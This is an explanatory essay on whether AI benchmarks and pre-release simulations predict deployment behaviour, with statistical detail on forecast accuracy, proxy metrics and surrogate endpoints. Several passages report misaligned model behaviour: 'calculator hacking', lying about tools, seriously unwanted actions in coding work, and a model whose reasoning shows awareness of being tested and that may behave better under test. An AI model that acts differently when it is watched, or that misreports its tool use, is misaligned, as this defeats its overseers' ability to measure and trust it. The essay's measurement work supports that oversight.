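
Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, an evaluation built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Challenging Prompts got the direction right in 7 of the same 13 cases (54%). The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods differed. Three of these cases concerned extremism, for which Challenging Prompts recorded no failures by any release and so could not predict a change. Counting those three as errors is reasonable when judging which method is more useful, but they are weak evidence of how well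 Challenging Prompts works when it does record failures. Across all the behaviours tracked, including those that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation was right for 84% of the larger changes.

Behaviours measured on one release are not independent, because they share its model, traffic and grader, so one fault can affect many forecasts. For GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted that all nine kinds of disallowed content would become rarer, and six did. Those nine predictions are close to a single prediction that the new model would be safer.

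The earlier formula for averaging benchmarks shows roughly how much correlated errors reduce the evidence. If the forecast errors for 20 behaviours on one release correlate at 0.3, they are equivalent to 20/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or about three, independent errors. The 60 pairs from the three releases would then count as about nine, or fewer if the same fault in the simulation affects several releases. The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and three releases are too few to estimate it well.

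### Comparison with the previous release's rates

*Forecast Verification*, a page from the weather and climate research centre CAWCR, defines a forecast's skill as its accuracy relative to a simple reference forecast, such as assuming that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-5.4 and found no evidence that the simulation predicted its rates more accurately than GPT-5.2's rates did (p = 0.6567). The simulation's error was smaller for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average error was not smaller.

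The average depends heavily on the common behaviours. For fabricated facts, the simulation predicted 127.2 per 100,000, the previous rate was 267.7 and the actual rate was 322.3. Without this behaviour, the simulation would have done better on average than the previous rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggests that removing identifying details may cause false positives for fabricated facts. But dropping a behaviour after seeing that it worsened the simulation's result would be no more legitimate than dropping a release for the same reason.

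The simulation's forecast was more often closer than the previous rate when a behaviour's rate changed more. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This is partly to be expected, because the previous rate is nearly right whenever little changes. A safety team also can't know before release which behaviours will change, so it can't use this result to decide which forecast to trust.

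### A line fitted to three releases

The comparison with Challenging Prompts comes closest to the usual question of whether a benchmark predicts deployment. The evaluation gives a failure rate on difficult prompts, which is much higher than the rate in ordinary use. To convert one into the other, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each behaviour:

log(production rate) = α × log(evaluation failure rate) + β

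They estimated α and β from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used GPT-5.4's evaluation result to make a forecast. A line has two unknowns, so three releases leave only one degree of freedom for judging its fit.

Some of the resulting lines make little sense. For sexual content, among the three earlier releases, those that failed the evaluation more often happened to have lower production rates, so the line slopes downwards. GPT-5.4 failed 6.7% of the time, up from 3.9% for GPT-5.2, so the line predicted a fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000. The actual rate rose to 110.2. In the test of direction, the same increase in failures had counted as a correct prediction that the rate would rise.

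Help with non-violent crime shows a different problem. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the evaluation, which was far outside the range of the earlier releases, and the forecast from the line was 0.7. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0.

Across nine behaviours, the simulation's forecasts had a lower average error than these converted forecasts (one-sided p = 0.0469, two-sided p = 0.094). The test takes the difference between the two methods' errors for each behaviour, then flips the signs of the nine differences in every possible combination. Of the 512 combinations, 24 give an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed one. The test treats the nine behaviours as independent, although all of them come from one release.

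The p-value was 0.13 with the forecasts made before GPT-5.4's release, 0.006 after Williams and colleagues improved the simulation, and 0.047 after they corrected an error in the fitted lines. They made the correction after seeing the results, so they don't treat the final figure as confirmatory. Nearly all of the simulation's advantage comes from three behaviours: sexual content, non-violent crime and extremism. The result is stronger evidence against fitting a separate line to three releases than against the evaluation itself.

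### Rates that change within one deployment

The correlations above use a single production rate per behaviour for each release, but Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week within a deployment than between releases. The median variation was larger within deployments, but for the quarter of behaviours that varied most, the differences between releases were larger. The analysis covers GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 but not GPT-5.4, whose data cover too short a period.

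The rate of a behaviour could change even if the model stays the same. Users may make different requests when school starts or a new feature appears. OpenAI also changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, and made other adjustments during these deployments. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes.

Part of the variation must also be chance. The roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5 span about 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. A behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would appear once or twice in a typical week, and a few extra cases would double or triple its weekly rate.

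A ranking of releases can depend on which weeks the outcome covers. GPT-5.4's rates come from two weeks that began a week after launch, while GPT-5's come from three months. More conversations from the same two weeks would reduce the counting noise, but they wouldn't show what the rate would have been at another time of year. Large changes, such as a threefold rise in hateful content from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, are less likely to result from the choice of weeks than the changes of 10% or 20% that make up much of the data.

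If traffic changes this quickly, the most recent conversations should give better forecasts than a long history. Williams and colleagues also suggest this, though they sampled from a longer period for their own forecasts.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can replay only public ChatGPT conversations, such as those in WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 of them. Forecasts based on these replays were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time.

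Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five OpenAI models by adding o3 and GPT-5. They report a pooled correlation of 0.65, but also ranked the five models separately for each behaviour. Across 18 behaviours, the average rho between the WildChat ranking and the production ranking was 0.57. Unlike the pooled correlation, this average is direct evidence of how well WildChat data ranks releases.

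The average of 0.57 is far above the −0.05 calculated earlier for the private conversations, although WildChat is older and less like current use. One likely reason is that every model answered the same WildChat conversations, so differences in prompts could not affect the ranking. The two figures also cover different models and behaviours, and a wider range of models would raise the correlation.

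Sheahan and Carroll report a p-value of 0.00002 for these rankings. Five models have 120 possible orders, so a test that treated the models as the sample and shuffled them in the same way for every behaviour could not give a p-value below 1/120, or about 0.008. Their test must have treated each behaviour as separate evidence. But if one model is worse than the others at most things, it will rank badly for many behaviours at once, and the test will count that one difference many times.

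Six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents, such as lying about tools, had forecast errors about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviours. This is probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, a tool from Anthropic that tests models in invented conversations. Eleven models from several developers ranked almost identically on both (rho = 0.97). This correlation is between two tests and doesn't measure agreement with real use. They acknowledge that both tests may be measuring the same general quality.

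### One release is enough to test a rate

Forecasting an actual rate has a large advantage over ranking releases, because a forecast can be tested on a single release. For calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In 700,000 conversations, that is the difference between 12 cases and about 246, so the forecast was wrong by far more than sampling error can explain.

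Most forecasts were much closer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 7. That may be accurate enough for a safety team to tell whether a problem affects one reply in 1,000 or one in 100,000. The method can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, which may include some of the most dangerous ones.

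Forecasting rates also makes it easier to find out why a forecast was wrong. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the resulting rates with its production rates. Any large difference had to come from the simulation, because the model and the conversations were the same. Simulation error accounted for most of the largest forecast errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. A developer can run the same check on its current model before trusting a forecast for the next one.

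The simulation can also reveal behaviours that nobody was looking for. An automated search through the simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. It was the only significant new form of misalignment the researchers knew of in these deployments, so any estimate of how many others such a search would miss rests on one success.

One accurate set of forecasts doesn't establish that the next will be accurate, and a track record is hard to build if the method keeps changing. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. By July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had changed its simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's actual rates. The card reports median errors of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, but these come from GPT-5.5 replaying its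 own conversations. They measure how realistic the simulation is and leave out the error from users sending a new model different requests.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, OpenAI mainly forecast changes in behaviour between the old and new models by having both replay the same conversations. This cancels simulation errors that affect both models equally. The card lists four changes in ChatGPT behaviour as significant at a threshold of 0.1, with no correction for the number of behaviours tested. With 20 behaviours and no real changes, that threshold could produce about two false alarms on average. In a separate simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size.

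OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides the newest forecast, comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 replayed internal coding tasks. It reports 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. If the flags are independent, a gap this large would rarely arise by chance, so Astra very probably behaves better on these tasks. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real work. Among tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Checking the forecast would require flag rates from both models in real coding work, and would add one more release to the record.

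## Study designs that get more from few releases

Careful analysis cannot produce a precise correlation from twelve related releases with noisy outcomes. A better study design can remove differences between products, measure outcomes more precisely or add rows to the dataset. Each improvement requires traffic, time or extra assumptions, and some change the question the study answers.

### Successive versions of one product

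One design follows a single product through its updates. The analyst runs the same benchmark on the versions before and after each update, measures the deployment outcome over equal periods before and after, and records whether the score and the outcome moved in the same direction. Most of what differs between products, such as their customers, stays the same in this design.

*CodeReviewBench* reported that its benchmark agreed with the deployment outcome on five updates out of five. If the benchmark had no predictive value, it would have a 50% chance of agreeing on each update, and the probability of five agreements would be 1/32, or 0.031. Five is the smallest number of updates that can reach significance in a one-sided test at the 5% level, and all five must agree. A benchmark that is right 80% of the time would achieve this in only 33% of studies. With 16 updates, 12 agreements are enough,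 and the same benchmark would get at least 12 in 80% of studies. With 18 updates, the threshold is 13 and the power is 87%. A two-sided test needs 20 updates for 80% power.

A hit rate of 80% also requires a strong correlation between changes in the benchmark and changes in the outcome. If both are normally distributed around zero, the correlation must be 0.81. A correlation of 0.60 gives a hit rate of only 70%, and a two-sided sign test would need about 45 updates to detect it. Testing the correlation directly would take about 23, because that test uses the sizes of the changes as well as their signs.

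As with *CodeReviewBench*, the two measures can also agree just because most updates are improvements. In the twelve-release example, each developer's three releases make two updates, or eight in all. The benchmark rank improved in all eight and the outcome rank in six, so they agreed six times. But the rule "the newer version is better" would also have been right six times, so these updates are no evidence for the benchmark. If chance agreement is 68%, as in the earlier calculation, it takes about 85 updates to distinguish a hit rate of 80% from chance. A better test is whether the updates with larger benchmark gains also had larger outcome gains. Candidates the developer rejected after testing them on users are valuable here, because some of them made outcomes worse.

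Updates to one product share a developer, a grader and the software around the model, so a result may not hold for other products. Each version in the middle of a series also belongs to two comparisons. If version 2's deployment results are high by chance, the first update looks better than it was and the second looks worse. When the measured changes in benchmark score and deployment outcome are both mostly noise, the variance-inflation formula gives a factor of up to 1.5, so twelve updates can count as about eight independent ones. The analyst must also keep the old versions running, or save their benchmark results, and record what else changed in each update.

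### Random assignment in a staged rollout

A staged rollout with random assignment separates the effect of an update from the effects of everything else that changed during the rollout. To compare more than two releases, the developer randomly assigns each user to one release for the whole study, runs all the releases during the same weeks, and measures the same outcome for each.

Most rollouts compare a new release only with the one it replaces. To rank twelve releases, an analyst would have to add up a chain of these comparisons, and the estimated difference between the first and the twelfth would have a standard error √11, or about 3.3, times that of a single comparison. If every rollout also includes the same old release, any two releases can be linked through that release with two comparisons, and the factor falls to about 1.4. However, some users would keep getting an outdated model.

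Traffic is the other main constraint. Suppose the outcome is the share of users who complete a task. Detecting a difference between 40% and 41% with 80% power takes about 38,000 users per release, or about 450,000 for twelve releases.

The rollout also has to last long enough. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Typical product experiments run for three days to three months, and the experts thought effects seldom change sign afterwards. Changes to content quality are one exception. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. A model that flatters its users could show the opposite pattern, an early gain followed by a loss, so two weeks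 may be too short to measure an outcome such as retention.

Even where the sign is stable, short tests can miss real gains. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts from 14 days of data with 63-day results for 1,098 versions of features at Netflix. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, probably because most versions showed no clear effect in either. But the forecasts missed up to 35% of the versions that would have qualified for launch on their 63-day results.

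Randomly assigning users to models removes confounding from the outcomes, but it does not add models. It can still raise the effective number of releases somewhat, because every developer's releases then serve the same customer population. Suppose one product serves all twelve releases to random users, and the outcome's intraclass correlation falls from 0.77 to 0.30 while the benchmark's stays at 0.77. The effective number of releases rises from 5.5 to 8.2, and the interval around a correlation of 0.60 narrows from (−0.57, 0.97) to (−0.24, 0.93). The result applies only to that product's users.

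### Past A/B tests as additional rows

Online platforms face a similar problem when they look for a quick measure, such as clicks in the first week, that predicts a slow one, such as whether people still use the service six months later. They call the quick measure a proxy metric. They have far more data points than a study of AI releases, because every past A/B test (a randomized comparison of a product change with the existing version) supplies one. According to Sigerson and colleagues, large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, but few run many long ones. A model developer could build a similar archive from every candidate, fine-tuned variant and system-prompt change it has tested on users, as long as each has a benchmark score. The conclusion would then be about such changes, many of which are smaller than the difference between two releases.

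Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this with 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system. In such tests, the proxy and the outcome share sampling error because they are measured on the same users. If one group happens to get more active people, both measures rise. The researchers' hierarchical model separates the correlation between the true effects from the correlation between the errors, which it can estimate from the users within each test. In their made-up example, the true effects correlate at 0.2, and the errors correlate at 0.7 and have twice the variance, so the raw correlation would be (0.2 + 2 × 0.7)/3, or 0.53. In the real tests, the errors of many proxies correlated at about 0.6 with those of the long-term outcome.

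Even a proxy with no shared error has its own noise. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore judge a proxy by its quality, the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-term effect. Quality equals the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome, multiplied by the square root of the proxy's reliability. If effects are normally distributed around zero, the measured proxy effect and the true long-term effect have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(quality)/π. The best combination of proxies had a quality of 0.30, which means the right sign about 60% of the time. The best available proxy can therefore be weak even when there are hundreds of experiments to identify it.

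A simpler way to remove shared sampling error is to measure the proxy on a random half of the users and the outcome on the other half. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) applied this to 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies. The standard way of ranking proxies scored 0.56 when each launch decision and its payoff came from the same customers, and 0.25 when they came from separate customers. An offline benchmark shares this error only if its prompts come from the same users as the outcome.

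Estimating the shared error and subtracting it can make a ranking of proxies worse. In Provenzano's example, two proxies have true covariances with the outcome of 1.0 and 0.8, and error covariances of 1.0 and 0.4. The raw totals are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the error exactly shrinks the gap to 0.2 but doesn't reduce the noise from having few experiments, so ranking the two proxies equally reliably takes 16 times as many experiments. In simulations based on the real archive, uncorrected correlations ordered 82% of proxy pairs correctly, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. This happens when better proxies also have more shared error, as they did in this archive. There is no reason to expect that pattern when the shared error comes from an AI grader that favours one developer's style.

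Provenzano also found that a few experiments with extreme effects dominated the archive. An index of how evenly the experiments contribute had a median of 10, which is very low, since 262 normally distributed effects would score about 87. The index isn't comparable with the effective number of releases used here, because even normally distributed effects score far below their actual count. An archive of 50 model candidates could likewise depend on two or three large upgrades.

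*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) used 123 past tests at Netflix to estimate how much the company's main outcome would have improved under different launch rules, such as launching whichever version had the largest significant gain on a new proxy. A model developer could use the same method to compare "release the candidate with the highest benchmark score" with "release the newest candidate". If the two rules do about equally well, the benchmark adds little to that decision, even if it correlates well with outcomes.

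### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Clinical researchers have fewer trials than platforms have A/B tests, so their position is closer to that of someone comparing AI releases. A surrogate endpoint is an early measure, such as the time until a cancer grows, that stands in for a later one, such as survival. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) separates two questions. The first, at the level of individuals, is whether patients whose cancer grows later also live longer. The second, at the level of trials, is whether treatments that delay growth more also extend life more. Only the second corresponds to choosing a model, because a benchmark grader could be good at telling which conversations went well and still put the models in the wrong order.

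Buyse and colleagues had four trials of ovarian cancer treatments, which was too few, so they split the two larger trials by hospital and kept the two smaller ones whole. Across the resulting 50 units, the treatment's effect on cancer growth explained about 94% of the variation in its effect on survival.

All 50 units behind the 94% figure compared the same two treatments, so they provide little evidence that the surrogate would work for a new drug. Similarly, a developer could split one rollout into 50 countries or customers. With a separate benchmark score for each, this could show whether the benchmark predicts where that release helps most, but not how well the benchmark ranks other releases. Some of the units were also very small, with as few as two patients, and both effects came from the same patients, so shared sampling error probably contributed to the 94%. A model that allows for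 this error gave a similar estimate of 95%, but its standard error was nearly six times as large.

Such models often can't be fitted with few trials. When Buyse and colleagues simulated trials that differed little from one another, the fitting procedure found a solution in 98% of runs with 50 trials, 83% with 20 and 44% with 10. Even when the procedure finds a solution, the estimate can be imprecise. *Evaluation of surrogacy in the multi-trial setting based on information theory* simulated a strong surrogate with a trial-level R² of 0.90. With ten trials of 60 patients each, the typical interval ran from 0.35 to 0.98.

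Medicine also shows why one disagreement between a surrogate and the outcome it stands for proves little. In simulations of cancer screening with a valid surrogate, *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* found 76% power to detect an effect on the surrogate but only 37% power to detect one on deaths. Many trials would therefore show a significant effect on the surrogate but not on deaths. For the same reason, a release that clearly improves on a safety benchmark without a significant fall in misbehaviour doesn't refute the benchmark.

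### Pooling families and benchmarks in one model

With several releases per developer, an analyst could fit one line to all of them or a separate line for each developer. The first ignores differences between developers, and the second leaves three points per line. A hierarchical model is a compromise called partial pooling. It gives each developer i its own line but assumes that the slopes come from a common distribution:

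outcome = aᵢ + bᵢ × benchmark score + error, with bᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean b and variance τ²

The model pulls the developers' slopes together when τ is small, but less so as τ grows, until they are almost separate. The Bayesian version also needs priors, which are distributions over the values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data.

Collier, Haaland and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bayesian hierarchical meta-regression methods and evaluating the influence of priors*, tested partial pooling on simulated kidney-disease trials, with three subgroups of 15 trials each. When every subgroup had a true slope of −0.45, fitting one subgroup separately gave an average interval from −1.44 to 0.33, and partial pooling narrowed it to −0.67 to −0.24. Partial pooling can make estimates less accurate when subgroups differ. In one case, a weak surrogate's true R² was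 0.35, but separate fits estimated it at 0.45 and partial pooling at 0.53, because pooling borrowed from subgroups where the surrogate worked better. Collier and colleagues also warn that a few subgroups contain very little information about how much subgroups differ, so the prior on τ matters a great deal.

The same is true of the correlation itself. In the twelve-release example, the four developers' averages have a correlation of 0.60, which is 0.693 on Fisher's scale, with a variance of about 1.18. If the prior is normal on this scale, the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and 0.693, each weighted by one over its variance. The table shows what three analysts would conclude from the same four averages.

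| Prior | Range before the data (95%) | Estimate after the data | Range after the data (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, centred on 0 | −0.53 to 0.53 | 0.05 | −0.48 to 0.55 |
| Optimistic, centred on 0.70 | 0.27 to 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.28 to 0.89 |
| Vague, centred on 0 | −0.96 to 0.96 | 0.31 | −0.81 to 0.94 |

The sceptic's and the optimist's estimates barely change, because the data get only 7% of the weight. With 40 developers and the same observed correlation, their estimates would be 0.47 and 0.63. A uniform prior from −1 to 1, which Jäger used in an analysis of 422 languages, is similar to the vague prior. It has little effect with hundreds of languages, but with four developers it pulls the estimate about halfway to zero on Fisher's scale. An analyst with four families should report results under at least two different priors, and shouldn't present any single result as what the data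 show.

Partial pooling also works across benchmarks, where it corrects for the luck involved in picking the best one. Suppose 20 benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, and the best has 0.75. If half of the variance between them on Fisher's scale is noise, pooling lowers the best benchmark's correlation to about 0.64. It doesn't make the average much more certain, because all 20 correlations come from the same releases.

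Analysts can also test fewer predictors. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. An analyst can estimate those two numbers from all 84 models without deployment outcomes, then use the few releases that have outcomes to test two predictors instead of 133.

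### Forecasts frozen before release

Freezing a forecast before each release prevents a developer from choosing the benchmark, outcome and models that fit best, as it could with a correlation computed afterwards. The developer records the benchmark version, the model's configuration, the outcome, the weeks it will cover, the predicted value and a 90% interval, then deposits the record somewhere the developer can't change it. After the release, the developer scores the forecast against the actual outcome and compares it with a simple alternative, such as predicting no change since the last release.

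Four developers with three releases a year each would need 16 months to collect 16 forecasts. The forecast intervals can be checked earlier. If they are well calibrated and the errors are independent, four or more misses in twelve forecasts would happen less than 3% of the time, so that many misses suggests overconfidence.

Running an ordinary significance test after every release would produce too many false alarms. One remedy is to keep a running score that starts at 1. Suppose each forecast answers a question on which a guess would be right half the time, such as whether the release will improve the outcome by more than the developer's typical update. The analyst multiplies the score by 1.6 after a correct forecast and by 0.4 after a wrong one, and concludes that the forecasts beat guessing if the score ever reaches 20. Guessing would reach 20 at most 5% of the time, however often the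 analyst checks the score. Seven correct forecasts in a row are enough to reach 20, and a method that is right 80% of the time needs about 16 or 17 forecasts on average.

A developer that improves its method, as OpenAI did with its simulation, can keep its record continuous by running the old method alongside the new one for a while, though it has to do the work twice during that period.

### Data pooled across developers

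Because new families add the most information, the biggest gain would come from developers sharing results. They would have to agree on a benchmark run, an outcome and a grader, then report each release's outcome with its standard error. They could do this without sharing conversations, but subgroup analyses would need data on individual users. *Individual participant data meta‐analysis of intervention studies with time‐to‐event outcomes* notes the same limitation in medicine, where researchers with few trials can sometimes split them by hospital, but usually only if they have individual patients' records.

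Most benchmark scores are already public, but combining them takes care. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* cites evidence that a model's score on the same benchmark can differ by more than five points depending on the testing software. Deployment outcomes are harder to combine because developers have different products and customers. Comparing each release only with the same developer's previous one removes differences that stay constant, but it also discards the comparison between developers, which many buyers care about. A company that offers many developers' models in one product can measure them all in the same way, and is probably best placed to run such a study.

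### A plan for the twelve-release example

Suppose a coding product's owner has seen the correlation of 0.60 and wants a proper test. The target question is whether models that score higher on the benchmark also help this product's users complete more tasks. The smallest relationship worth finding is set at a true correlation of 0.80, at which the benchmark would pick the better of two releases about 80% of the time. The simulation method described earlier needs three changes to allow for families and noise:

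1. Draw a pair of values for each developer, one for the benchmark and one for the outcome, with a correlation of 0.80. Draw another such pair for each release and add the two, scaled so that three-quarters of the true variation lies between developers.
2. Add separate noise to each value, so that the benchmark has a reliability of 0.8 and the outcome 0.6.
3. Replace the exact critical value, which assumes unrelated releases, with the threshold that only 5% of runs exceed in either direction when the true correlation is zero. Then count how often rho passes it when the true correlation is 0.80.

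The earlier formulas roughly predict what the simulation would find. With a true correlation of zero, the usual threshold of 0.587 would produce false positives in about 11% of runs instead of 5%. The table therefore gives approximate power with a corrected threshold. Noise that differs from release to release makes related releases look less alike, so the effective number of releases here is 7.8 rather than 5.5. The last three designs assign users at random within one product and have four times as many users per release. Their power estimates assume that the developers' share of the true variation in outcomes falls from 75% to 35%.

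| Design | Releases | Effective number | Expected rho | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated releases, exact measurement | 12 | 12 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Unrelated releases, noisy measurement | 12 | 12 | 0.55 | 41% |
| Four developers, noisy measurement | 12 | 7.8 | 0.55 | 25% |
| Four developers, random assignment | 12 | 8.8 | 0.66 | 41% |
| Four developers with six releases each, random assignment | 24 | 12.6 | 0.66 | 61% |
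| Twelve developers with two releases each, random assignment | 24 | 20.3 | 0.66 | 85% |

The formulas are least reliable with four developers, where simulated figures could differ from theirs by ten points or more. The owner should also vary the assumptions, because the last design's power would fall to about 57% if the true correlation were 0.60.

The owner should fix a rule before seeing these figures, such as running the study only if its power is at least 80%. With the existing twelve releases, power is 25%. Random assignment and more users raise it to 41%, and doubling the number of releases from the same four developers also leaves it below 80%. If the product can offer two models from each of twelve developers, the owner should run the study that way, preferably with new releases, because the correlation of 0.60 in the old ones is already known. If it can't, the owner should publish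 the twelve rows and the correlation as a description, without claiming that the benchmark predicts outcomes.

Even with the best design in the table, an observed rho of 0.66 would have an interval from about 0.27 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the benchmark could replace a trial with users.

### Reporting checklist

In medicine, researchers have often declared surrogates valid on thin evidence. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* reviewed 47 studies that did so for one cancer measure, and 15 of them gave no quantitative argument. Medical researchers now have reporting checklists for surrogate endpoints, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* for study plans and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* for results. A comparison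 of a benchmark with deployment outcomes should report:

- the decision it is meant to inform, and the models to which the conclusion should apply
- every release considered, with its developer, base model if known, date and configuration, and the reason for any exclusion
- the outcome's definition and dates, how users came to use each release, and any grader or prompts shared with the benchmark
- the scores and outcomes themselves, with their reliabilities
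- the number of releases and families, and the effective number under several assumptions about how alike relatives are
- the correlation with its interval, and how it changes without each family
- how many benchmarks, outcomes and settings the analysts tried
- the simulated power and the assumptions behind it, or a statement that the result is only descriptive
- for a Bayesian analysis, the priors and the results under at least one alternative
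- for a forecast, the date the analysts froze it and every later change to the method
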